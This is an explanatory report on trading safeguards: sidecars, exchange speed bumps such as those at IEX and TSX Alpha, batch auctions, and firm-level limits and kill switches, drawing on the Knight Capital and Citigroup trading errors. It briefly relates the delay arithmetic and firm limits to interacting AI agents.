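Park, Eom and Jang examined that question with minute-by-minute data on 275 sidecars between 1997 and 2004. For each sidecar, they sorted stocks by the imbalance between program traders' buying and selling in the previous five minutes, then compared those with the largest imbalances to those with none.

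The heavily sold stocks didn't rebound, as they should have if program selling had pushed prices too low and the sidecar had given buyers time to notice. Prices were also more volatile over the next 20 minutes than in the 20 minutes before, both for stocks with heavy program trading and for those without it. A market in trouble may become more volatile whatever the exchange does, so the increase doesn't mean that sidecars caused the volatility. The missing rebound is more informative because it suggests that many of the price changes reflected real news.

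The researchers also compared real sidecars with near misses, when futures came within one percentage point of the threshold for at least a minute without setting off a sidecar. They concluded that the rule affected index arbitrage more than other program trading, and recommended reconsidering whether it should cover all program trades. Near misses involve smaller price movements than real sidecars, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of larger price movements.

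The data offer some evidence against the magnet effect here. A rush to beat the sidecar should have affected every kind of program trade, since the rule stops them all. Instead, the imbalance before a sidecar grew much more in index arbitrage than in other program trades, as one would expect if news was arriving through the futures market.

The same researchers had found in earlier work that sidecars reduced temporary price swings before July 1998, but that most of this benefit then disappeared. The older design kept program orders waiting for 48 minutes on average and ended when futures recovered, not after a fixed time. Delaying those orders is unlikely to have calmed the whole market unless they were concentrated in the worst minutes, because program trading made up only 0.4 percent of all trading in 1997 and 1.7 percent in 1998. By 2004 the share had risen to 8.6 percent, yet the sidecar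 seemed to achieve less.

### Which orders count as automated?

Any brake that applies only to machines needs a test for recognizing them. The NYSE's old test for program trading was whether someone traded at least fifteen stocks at once. In the 1980s that was a reasonable sign that a computer was involved, because trading so many stocks together was hard by hand. The Korea Exchange still uses a similar test. On KOSDAQ, it defines program trading as index arbitrage, or one person trading ten or more stocks from the index simultaneously. The table applies that definition to a sell-side sidecar.

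| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| A trading firm's computer sells a basket of shares and buys futures to profit from a price gap | Waits five minutes |
| A pension fund sells ten stocks from the index at once | Waits five minutes |
| The same pension fund sells only nine of them | Trades |
| A high-frequency program sells one stock hundreds of times in a minute | Trades |
| A computer sells index futures | Trades |

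The rule thus restricts a slow pension fund but not the fastest trading algorithm. This flaw was minor when most computerized trading involved baskets of shares, but it matters much more now that algorithms trade single stocks at high speed. It is the critics' most convincing argument.

Definitions based on a trader's purpose have a different weakness, because an exchange can see how many stocks are in an order but not what the trader intends to do next. The NYSE defined index arbitrage as trading a basket of stocks together with an actual or intended trade in index futures or similar products, to profit from the price difference. In 1999 Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Smith Barney complained that new wording might catch strategies not normally called index arbitrage. The SEC told the exchange to interpret the wording with care, and noted that its staff had already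 spent several years helping firms work out which trades the rule covered. It thought the best long-term solution was to reconsider why the rule singled out index arbitrage at all.

Another difficulty is that Korean firms label their own program trades. A fund that replaces its shares with cheaper futures is following the logic of arbitrage, but it can report the sale as ordinary index trading. So can a firm that leaves some time between its share trade and its futures trade. Park, Eom and Jang suspected that many trades were mislabeled, because firms reported roughly equal amounts of the two categories. They had expected much more arbitrage, since Korea's futures market was so large compared with its stock market. Mislabeling arbitrage doesn't get an order past Korea's sidecar, which stops both categories, but it would under a rule limited to arbitrage, like New York's collar.

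Widening the definition to every automated order would remove the incentive to relabel trades or split up baskets. It would also cover the computers that now do much of the market making. Investors could still send orders by hand during the five minutes but would find far fewer buyers and sellers to trade with.

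## What does an exchange gain by delaying orders?

A speed bump delays messages regardless of who sends them, so it doesn't need a definition of an automated order, as a curb on program trading does. IEX, the US exchange best known for this, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). IEX co-founder Bollerman equates this to about a thousandth of a blink in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren’t Aware Of*. The delay gives IEX time to correct out-of-date prices before a faster trader can exploit them. It protects some investors' orders, but it hardly changes the number of orders or the speed of a crash.

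### How latency arbitrage works

US stocks trade on many exchanges at once, and news of a price change takes time to travel between them. Latency arbitrage means using a faster connection to trade against an order whose price is already out of date. It is a form of the sniping that Budish and colleagues describe, triggered by a price change at another exchange.

On IEX, the delay mainly protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange keeps adjusting to follow the best prices across all exchanges. Suppose the best bid for a stock is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02. A pension fund has a hidden order on IEX to buy 1,000 shares at the midpoint, $10.01. If the bid then falls to $9.98 and the offer to $10.00, the fund's order should move to $9.99, but IEX needs a moment to receive the new quotes and recalculate. The table uses invented times, except for the 350-microsecond delay.

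| Microseconds after the price change | Without a delay | With IEX's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quotes fall on other exchanges | Quotes fall on other exchanges |
| 200 | A fast trader's sell order arrives and trades at $10.01 | The sell order reaches IEX's entrance and begins its delay |
| 300 | IEX finishes recalculating, too late | IEX moves the pension fund's order to $9.99 |
| 550 | | The sell order arrives and finds a buyer at only $9.99 |

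Without the delay, the fast trader sells at $10.01, buys the shares back elsewhere at $10.00 and makes $10. The pension fund pays $20 more than it would have at the new midpoint. With the delay, the same trade would lose money. To profit, the trader's order would have to reach the entrance more than 350 microseconds before IEX finished recalculating.

### Which messages IEX delays

IEX's speed bump uses a box of coiled optical fibre to delay orders by 350 microseconds. The coil was originally 38 miles long, a distance light takes roughly 300 microseconds to travel through fibre. The rest of the delay came from the distance between IEX's entrance and its matching computer, and from the equipment along the way. In 2024, IEX moved the computer closer to the entrance and lengthened the coil to 44 miles to keep the total delay the same, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*.

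The SEC's 2016 order approving IEX as an exchange sets out which messages go through the coil:

- Every incoming order goes through it, as does every instruction to change or cancel an order.
- Price data from other exchanges bypasses it, so IEX learns of price changes without delay.
- IEX's own repricing of pegged orders happens inside its system and never enters the coil.
- Reports of trades and quotes go straight to the public data feed.

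Messages from IEX back to traders originally went through the coil too. This helped an investor who bought shares on IEX first and then on other exchanges, because the later orders could arrive before news of the first trade. By 2020 many firms were timing their orders to reach all exchanges at almost the same time, so IEX (2020) decided that faster confirmations mattered more than this protection. It cut the outgoing delay to 37 microseconds in February 2021. The 2024 move was due to make the delay negligible, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2024).

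The coil alone does not protect an ordinary displayed order with a fixed price. Suppose someone offers shares on IEX at $10.00 and the price on other exchanges rises to $10.01. The seller must send a message to change the price, while a fast trader sends an order to buy at $10.00. Both messages go through the same coil, so whichever enters it first still reaches the exchange first.

Rival exchanges and trading firms objected that this design favoured hidden orders over displayed ones, even though displayed orders show everyone else what a stock is worth. The SEC replied that any member of IEX could use pegged orders. That reply answers the objection about fairness between members but not the concern about prices, since a market with only pegged orders would have no prices of its own for them to follow.

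IEX later extended the protection to displayed orders. The SEC approved D-Limit orders, which rely on a formula that predicts when a stock's best price is about to change (Federal Register, 2020). For up to two milliseconds after the formula detects an unstable price, IEX moves any D-Limit order at that price one cent further away.

IEX's data from September 2019 show why it wanted this. The formula's signal was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007 percent of regular trading hours. IEX received 33.7 percent of its immediately tradable orders in those moments, which it considered evidence of latency arbitrage.

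Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected that IEX had not checked how many of these orders came from ordinary investors, or from traders buying all the shares available at one price on every exchange. This is a good objection because a large purchase of that kind makes prices unstable everywhere, so the part sent to IEX could arrive while the signal was on even if the buyer had no speed advantage. IEX responded that firms trading for themselves were more likely to trade against its waiting orders while the signal was on, and brokers acting for clients were more likely to do so at other times. This finding supports IEX's explanation, but it depends on how IEX classified its members' connections.

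*How Rigged Are Stock Markets?* (Bartlett and McCrary, 2016) suggests that a slow data feed isn't enough by itself to make sniping common. Bartlett and McCrary studied trades priced from the public data feed, which reported quotes an average of 1.13 milliseconds late. Traders who took waiting orders gained an average of only $0.0002 per share because the trades were priced from this feed instead of faster private ones. Bartlett and McCrary found little evidence that fast traders had initiated the trades to exploit stale quotes. IEX relies mainly on private feeds and is concerned with much shorter delays, so the study doesn't rule out sniping there.

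### Why a delay for everyone leaves the race unchanged

A symmetric delay applies equally to every message, while an asymmetric delay exempts some. Suppose news makes a market maker's quote stale. A sniper's order reaches the exchange's entrance 100 microseconds after the news, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 140 microseconds after it.

| Rule | Sniper's order takes effect | Cancellation takes effect | Winner |
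|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 microseconds | 140 microseconds | Sniper |
| 350 microseconds for both | 450 microseconds | 490 microseconds | Sniper |
| 350 microseconds for the order only | 450 microseconds | 140 microseconds | Market maker |

Delaying the sniper's order and the market maker's cancellation equally leaves the sniper 40 microseconds ahead, so both sides have as much reason as before to pay for faster connections. Exempting the cancellation from the 350-microsecond delay lets the market maker win whenever it is less than 350 microseconds behind. IEX's delay is symmetric for ordinary displayed orders and asymmetric for pegged orders.

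A random symmetric delay is meant to make speed less important, but it could increase the number of messages. If each message waits between one and three milliseconds, the sniper's 40-microsecond lead barely matters, and the sniper wins about 52 percent of the time. But if the sniper sends nine copies of the order, one of them will beat a single cancellation about nine times in ten. The market maker then has reason to send extra copies of the cancellation too. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, compare such copies to lottery tickets for a short delay.

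Longer delays don't necessarily end spending on speed either. *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) models high-frequency traders who both make markets and snipe. In this model, their demand for speed can rise as exchanges lengthen the delay.

### What changed when IEX became an exchange

IEX had operated as a private trading venue since October 2013. When it became an exchange in 2016, it moved stocks over in stages, alphabetically by symbol. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, used this schedule as a natural experiment. Because a symbol's place in the alphabet should have little to do with how the stock trades, Hu could compare stocks that had already moved with those that had not, while general market conditions affected both groups.

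Trading costs fell on average, and fell more in the stocks that IEX had traded most before the change. Traders with waiting orders also lost less when prices moved against them right after a trade, which is consistent with less sniping. Price discovery improved on average, but in the stocks IEX had traded most, one price movement became a better predictor of the next, which can mean that prices were taking longer to absorb news.

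IEX's private venue already had the coil, so the experiment changed how much of the market had to deal with the delay. Becoming an exchange also gave IEX a "protected" quote, meaning that other exchanges generally couldn't trade at a worse price while IEX displayed a better one. Markets Media's *SEC’s Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) quotes an early version of the study in which Hu, then at the SEC, says the two changes happened together. Hu also suggests that the results may come from a lower risk of sweeps, in which a trader takes shares on several exchanges at once. The study is therefore better evidence about the combined effect of these changes than about the effect of a 350-microsecond delay alone.

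IEX's small size is another reason for caution. It handled about 2 percent of US share trading in 2017, and about four-fifths of its trading used hidden orders, according to Chen and colleagues. If trading on IEX became 10 percent cheaper and nothing changed elsewhere, the market's average cost would fall by only 0.2 percent. Any larger improvement would have to come from changes on other exchanges, which are harder to attribute to IEX's delay.

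NYSE American, a smaller exchange in the NYSE group, introduced a similar 350-microsecond delay in July 2017, also with an exemption for certain hidden pegged orders. Zhu (2022) found that IEX's delay improved overall market quality, especially for more volatile stocks, while NYSE American's made little difference. This suggests that the delay alone does not explain the gains at IEX.

Theory also supports a modest benefit. *Order protection through delayed messaging* (2017) models the IEX design and predicts lower transaction costs and more accurate prices, but higher costs as traders compete for places in the queue. Overall, IEX's arrival as an exchange probably made trading slightly cheaper, though the delay may explain only part of the saving.

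### The Canadian delay that helped the fastest traders

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, reopened on 21 September 2015 with a random delay of one to three milliseconds on almost all incoming messages. For a higher fee, traders could use a type of displayed order that they could place and cancel without delay. These orders had to be large, at least 500 shares in most stocks, and could only wait in the book for someone else to trade with them.

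Suppose a fund wants to buy 3,000 shares at $20.00. The Toronto Stock Exchange has 1,500 for sale at that price, another exchange called Chi-X has 500, and Alpha has 1,000.

1. The fund sends orders to all three exchanges at the same moment.
2. The orders on Toronto and Chi-X trade immediately, while the third waits in Alpha's delay.
3. A fast market maker on Alpha sees the other two trades and cancels its offer of 1,000 shares, which it can do without waiting.
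4. The fund gets 2,000 shares at $20.00 and has to pay more for the rest.

Because Alpha's delay is random, the fund cannot time its three orders to take effect together. If the delay were fixed at two milliseconds, the fund could do so by sending its order to Alpha two milliseconds early.

Chen and colleagues studied 232 large Canadian stocks for six months before and six months after the change. When large trades used up all the shares available at the best price, 15 percent of the shares displayed on Alpha disappeared without trading before the change, and about two-thirds did after it. Market makers there traded less with large investors and more with people placing small orders, who are less likely to have information the market makers lack or to have more shares to sell.

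Alpha also changed its fees and lost its protected quote on the same day, so the delay was not the only possible cause. To isolate the delay's effect, the researchers compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with almost identical fees and no delay. When Alpha's book held no exempt orders, displayed shares vanished only about 6 percentage points more often on Alpha than on CX-2. When it did hold exempt orders, the gap widened by another 59 points. This is strong evidence that the exemption, rather than the fees, let market makers avoid large trades.

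Fast market makers earned over a cent more per share on Alpha than on CX-2, after allowing for price movements in the 20 seconds after each trade. Slower ones did worse on Alpha. Market makers on the other exchanges now faced a larger share of the big orders, and their losses from prices moving against them rose by 0.21 to 0.31 cents per share.

These market makers protected themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. In an earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues estimated that the gap grew by about 0.2 cents across the Canadian market, from an average of 3.47 cents. The whole increase came from stocks in which a single trade often used up all the shares available at the best price, where the gap widened by 0.3 to 0.45 cents.

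*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a paper published by the Bank of Canada, found no evidence that Alpha's redesign changed trading costs across the market. It concluded that Alpha had mostly attracted small orders that were already going to exchanges with unusual fees. The findings on overall costs conflict, though a market-wide average could easily miss an increase of a fifth of a cent limited to some stocks. The evidence that fast traders cancelled their orders is stronger than the evidence that everyone else paid more.

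IEX and Alpha differ mainly in who uses the extra time. The exchange itself uses it on IEX, adjusting prices by published rules for anyone who chooses the right kind of order. On Alpha, traders used it to decide whether to cancel, and only those who could react in less than a millisecond gained much. IEX's D-Limit orders narrow the difference, since they too can move away from a large investor whose trades elsewhere have made prices unstable.

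### Replacing the race with auctions

Budish and colleagues propose a more radical change: replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which are sealed auctions held at short, fixed intervals. An exchange might hold one every tenth of a second. It would collect orders during each interval without ranking them by arrival time, then find the price at which the most shares can trade and execute every trade at that price.

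Batch auctions reduce the value of speed in two ways. First, a small lead rarely matters. If auctions are held every tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster than a market maker gains an advantage only if news arrives in the last moments before an auction, which is about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Otherwise, the market maker can update its quote before the auction closes.

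The second is that traders have to compete on price. Suppose a market maker fails to update an offer of 100 shares at $10.00 after news has made them worth $10.05. In continuous trading, the first sniper buys them for $10.00. In an auction, arriving first doesn't help, so several snipers bid against one another until the price is close to $10.05, and the market maker loses little.

Unlike IEX's coil, an auction protects ordinary displayed orders without a formula to predict price changes, and unlike Alpha's delay, it doesn't exempt anyone. Investors have to wait up to a tenth of a second, which most wouldn't notice. American rules are a bigger obstacle, because they have traditionally protected an exchange's quote only if it is available immediately. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) relaxed this to allow delays too short to impair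 access to a quote. The SEC's earlier proposal had suggested that this meant less than a millisecond, but an auction could delay orders a hundred times longer than that.

### How long must a delay be to slow a cascade?

A fixed delay doesn't limit how many orders reach the market. If a program sends 1,000 orders a second through IEX's coil, 1,000 orders a second still reach the exchange, each 350 microseconds later. The delay slows only programs that wait for the result of one order before sending the next.

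In a feedback loop of selling, each sale responds to the one before, so a delay slows every round. If a round normally takes time R and the exchange adds a delay D, each round takes R + D. The loop runs at half its original pace when D equals R, and a delay much shorter than R has little effect.

| Loop | Reaction time | Effect of 350 microseconds | Delay that halves the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs next to an exchange's computer | 100 microseconds | Each round takes 4.5 times as long | 100 microseconds |
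| Orders for an S&P 500 fund near New York that respond to futures in Chicago | About 7.5 milliseconds | Each round takes 5 percent longer | About 7.5 milliseconds |
| Traders on an exchange floor in 2005 | 15 seconds | Almost none | 15 seconds |
| The large seller in the Flash Crash, which followed the previous minute's volume | 1 minute | Almost none | 1 minute |

The 100-microsecond figure is a rough lower limit based on a statement to the SEC by the trading firm Hudson River Trading, which said a millisecond was over ten times longer than most exchanges took to respond. The second figure comes from Aldrich and colleagues' measurements before the pause in the Flash Crash, and the third from the SEC's comparison of manual and automated markets.

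A very short delay can therefore slow the fastest loops considerably, but not enough for anyone to intervene. With 350 microseconds added to each round, 1,000 rounds would take 0.45 seconds instead of 0.1. The same delay barely affects slower loops. During the Flash Crash, the broad market fell for about four and a half minutes. If the whole fall had been an unbroken chain of 7.5-millisecond reactions, which certainly overstates their role, adding the delay to each of the 36,000 rounds would have prolonged the fall by about 13 seconds.

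Slowing a loop also doesn't stop it unless something else happens in the extra time. With IEX's delay, the three selling programs in the opening example would still sell the same 6,000 shares, finishing about a millisecond later. If new buyers bring orders for 500 shares a second, they need four seconds to replace the 2,000 shares that each program takes from the book. The delay plus the program's own reaction time would therefore have to be about four seconds to keep the price from falling further with each program's sales.

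A delay long enough to slow a crash would cause other problems. If it applied to everyone, market makers couldn't withdraw a stale quote for four seconds, so they would offer much worse prices or stop quoting. Exempting their cancellations would fix that, but it would also let them cancel as soon as they saw a wave of selling, much as fast traders did on Alpha. Sellers would then find fewer buyers when they most needed them.

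Batch auctions handle this better, because buyers can revise their orders until each auction closes, and a program that waits for the last price can react only once per auction. With an auction every tenth of a second, the three programs would take about 0.3 seconds to sell, compared with about 0.02 seconds if each reacted in 7.5 milliseconds. Even 0.3 seconds is far too short for new buyers to bring enough orders. Stopping a cascade would require a much longer interval between auctions than stopping sniping does, and auctions that far apart would work more like a series of brief trading halts.

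The same calculation applies to the deliberate delays that some researchers have proposed for AI agents that react to one another. If an agent takes ten seconds to read another agent's message and act on it, a 350-microsecond delay would make no practical difference. A 50-second delay would stretch each round to a minute and slow a chain of reactions to a sixth of its former pace. The operator could still make up the lost output by running more agents, unless their number was capped too.

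## What stops one firm's runaway algorithm?

A speed bump delays a broken program's orders but lets them all through. Stopping the program requires a limit on the firm that runs it, and the limit has to work automatically because staff may take a long time to find the fault. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

### How Knight lost $460 million

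Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The fault was in Knight's router, a program that ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

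1. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares of a customer's order had already traded. Without that count, Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete. Nobody retested it.
2. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that its customers could join a new NYSE program for small investors. The new code reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg.
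3. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders however many shares had already traded.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second on average. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74 that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Knight's share price fell 75 percent in two days, and at least two financial institutions stopped trading with it, according to *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012).

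Knight had warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account for trades the firm's systems couldn't match to customers' orders. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

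Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the problem while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made Power Peg start on those servers too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight already used the necessary technique in one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

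### Why market-level brakes made little difference

Knight's mistaken purchases and sales were almost equal in value, so they largely cancelled out across the market. The S&P 500 finished the day down 0.3 percent, according to Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. That drop was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt.

Individual stocks moved much more. In 37 of them, the price changed by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Trading paused in only five stocks. A 10 percent move spread evenly over 45 minutes is about 0.2 percent a minute, too slow to trigger the single-stock circuit breakers of the time or Limit Up-Limit Down, which began the following year.

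In a statement quoted in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, argued that the circuit breakers had helped limit the impact. They may well have done so in the five stocks that paused. But Knight's router was trading 154 stocks, and a pause in one doesn't affect a program's orders in the others.

Cancelling trades afterwards helped Knight only a little. The NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, and only those at prices at least 30 percent away from the opening price (Los Angeles Times, *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares*, 2012). A lower threshold would have saved Knight more money at the expense of those who traded with it in good faith.

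### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The United States already had a rule meant to prevent such accidents. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Until then, some brokers had let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice called naked access.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why checks must come before a trade. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

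The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), sets these main requirements for a broker:

- It must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit.
- It must reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates.
- It must keep the financial checks under its own direct and exclusive control, so that customers can't loosen them.
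- It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule lets each broker decide how high to set its limits. That is reasonable, because an amount that would ruin a small broker is routine for a large one, but a broker can then set limits too loose to be useful.

A limit's effect also depends on whether it counts waiting orders. Suppose a firm with a $10 million limit already holds $9 million of shares and sends five $1 million buy orders at once. If the check counts only completed trades, all five orders pass and the firm can end up with $14 million of shares. If it also counts waiting orders, only the first passes. Knight's position limits left out waiting orders.

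An even simpler check, comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, would have caught Power Peg. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next order must be wrong. Knight had no such check. When its compliance staff prepared for the new rule, they mostly listed the controls they already had and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

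Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was 38 times as large as the penalty, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems had similar weaknesses.

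### Who holds the kill switch?

A pre-trade check blocks the next order, while a kill switch also cancels orders already waiting at exchanges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, requires trading firms and brokers to have a kill switch. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires the same of exchanges and other trading venues.

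| Who holds the switch | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every exchange | Staff must first realize that their own program is at fault |
| Broker | Cancel a client's waiting orders | It doesn't cover orders that the client sends through other brokers |
| Exchange | Cancel a member's waiting orders and suspend its access | It covers only that exchange |

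An exchange can use its kill switch when a firm asks for help because it can't delete its own orders, when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm. A member's clearing firm can also ask for a suspension. This lets outsiders act while the firm's own staff are still confused. But an exchange doesn't see the customer orders behind a router's output, so it may struggle to distinguish a malfunction from an aggressive strategy.

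A kill switch can't undo completed trades. If Knight's positions grew steadily, disconnecting the router after ten minutes would still have left the firm with positions worth about $1.5 billion. Shutting a program down can also do harm. If a program stops after buying futures and selling only half of the matching shares, the firm is exposed to price changes, and the sudden loss of a large market maker reduces liquidity for everyone. The European rules therefore require firms to be able to shut down a trading system without causing disorderly trading. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader or client, behind every order, which Knight's staff couldn't do quickly.

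### Caps on orders per second

European venues must also limit how many orders each member can send per second. They must publish their policy on these caps, including what happens after a member reaches one, but they don't have to publish the number. Keeping it secret may make it harder for a firm to operate just below the cap, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the caps are low enough to contain a faulty program or only low enough to protect the venue's computers. Those computers must be able to handle twice the highest message rate of the past five years.

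Firms need their own message limits and a "repeated automated execution throttle", the regulation's term for a control that counts how many times a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a preset number. The system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. Despite its name, the throttle stops a program instead of slowing it, which suits a fault like Power Peg, where every additional trade is a mistake.

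Automatic limits are necessary because a trading program can make thousands of trades before anyone can read even a prompt alert. The European rules require an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight's router averaged about 7,400 trades and $12 million of added positions every five seconds.

Another European measure, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566*, deals with the ratio of a member's unexecuted orders to its completed trades. It targets firms that send a market large numbers of orders that rarely trade. It probably would not have caught Knight, because so many of Knight's orders did trade.

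In a February 2025 circular, India's market regulator, SEBI, required private investors who write their own trading programs to register any program that exceeds a certain number of orders per second. SEBI left the industry to propose the number, and the National Stock Exchange set it at ten, Tiwari (2025) reported in *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August*. The threshold applies separately on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors.

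An investor whose program sends fewer than ten orders a second doesn't have to register it individually, but all orders that clients' programs send to brokers still carry a tag that marks them as algorithmic (NSE, 2025). If a program sends more than ten, the broker must reject the excess unless the program is registered, as the brokerage Kotak Neo explains in *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules*. After requests from brokers and software vendors, SEBI postponed the start of the rules from August to October 2025.

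The Indian threshold mainly triggers closer supervision, since investors who register can exceed it. It still limits the damage from an unregistered program. In the SEC's example, a cap of ten orders a second would have reduced the two-minute total from $720 million to $7.2 million. But this cap doesn't limit the size of each order. If the same program sent orders for 30,000 shares instead of 300, the total would be $720 million again, so a firm also needs a cap on value.

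### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Citigroup's value limits stopped most of a mistaken order in London on 2 May 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order was to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

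The trader checked a field that normally showed the order's total value. Because a data feed was unavailable, the software used a price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises big banks in the UK, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click.

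| Limit | Threshold | Could the trader override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one company's shares | $2 billion | No |
| Number of one company's shares | 200 million | No |
| Value of one company's shares | $50 million | Yes |
| Share of a stock's average daily volume | 30 percent | Yes |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Yes |

The last warning mattered most, but it left out the basket's value because of the missing data. A final window showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

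| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of closed markets or missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

In about 14 minutes, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, only 0.3 percent of the mistaken order. The total was this small partly because of the hard blocks and partly because the trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the whole day. Most of the later suspensions seem to have come from a limit on message rates, since the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 234 alerts of that kind. These limits gave the people monitoring trades time to act, but they didn't use it. One team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts. Another team, covering for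 absent colleagues, was phoning trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The trader eventually noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

An index of shares in continental Europe fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sales, but the timing makes Citigroup's order the most likely cause, especially on a British public holiday, when trading is often thin. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

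A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by the time of the error its limit was $4 billion. The London desk adopted the same limit 11 days after the error. That is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it stops only very large errors. Citigroup also lowered the hard block on each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million, which would catch some smaller errors.

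Hard blocks sometimes stop a trade that a firm intends to make. The European rules then allow a temporary exception for that specific trade if the firm's risk staff check it and a designated person approves it. This is much safer than letting a trader under time pressure dismiss several hundred warnings at once.

### When to limit one firm and when to limit everyone

A limit on one firm is the right tool when disconnecting that firm would end the problem. That was true of Knight and, as far as anyone can tell, of Citigroup. Both errors exceeded limits the firms could have set in advance, such as the size of a customer's order or the most that one desk should sell. These limits don't require a judgment about what the market should do, and they can block a mistake before the first bad trade. Firms can apply them to a trading agent built on a language model as well as to a simple router. A market-wide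 halt would also have stopped Knight, but it would have stopped all unrelated trading too.

Limits on single firms don't work when the danger comes from the combined effect of many firms, as in the opening example of a cascade. If 50 firms are each allowed to sell $100 million of shares a minute, together they can sell $5 billion a minute without any of them breaking a rule. Only a brake that responds to total sales, or to their effect on prices, can stop that.

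In the Flash Crash, the largest seller's program needed a minimum price, and the whole market needed price bands to block trades in individual stocks at absurd prices.

A market-wide pause is also useful when nobody yet knows which firm is responsible. Knight's staff couldn't trace their own trades, and Citigroup's monitoring team searched the news to explain a fall that their own firm was probably causing. But a pause can't replace limits on individual firms, because a faulty program that is still connected can start trading again as soon as the pause ends.

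Firms also have to keep their limits up to date. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of any stock whose price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised that limit from 5 to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. Two years later, the system suspended only 8 of the 284 mistaken orders that reached it.

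## How did fast traders resist the brakes or escape them?

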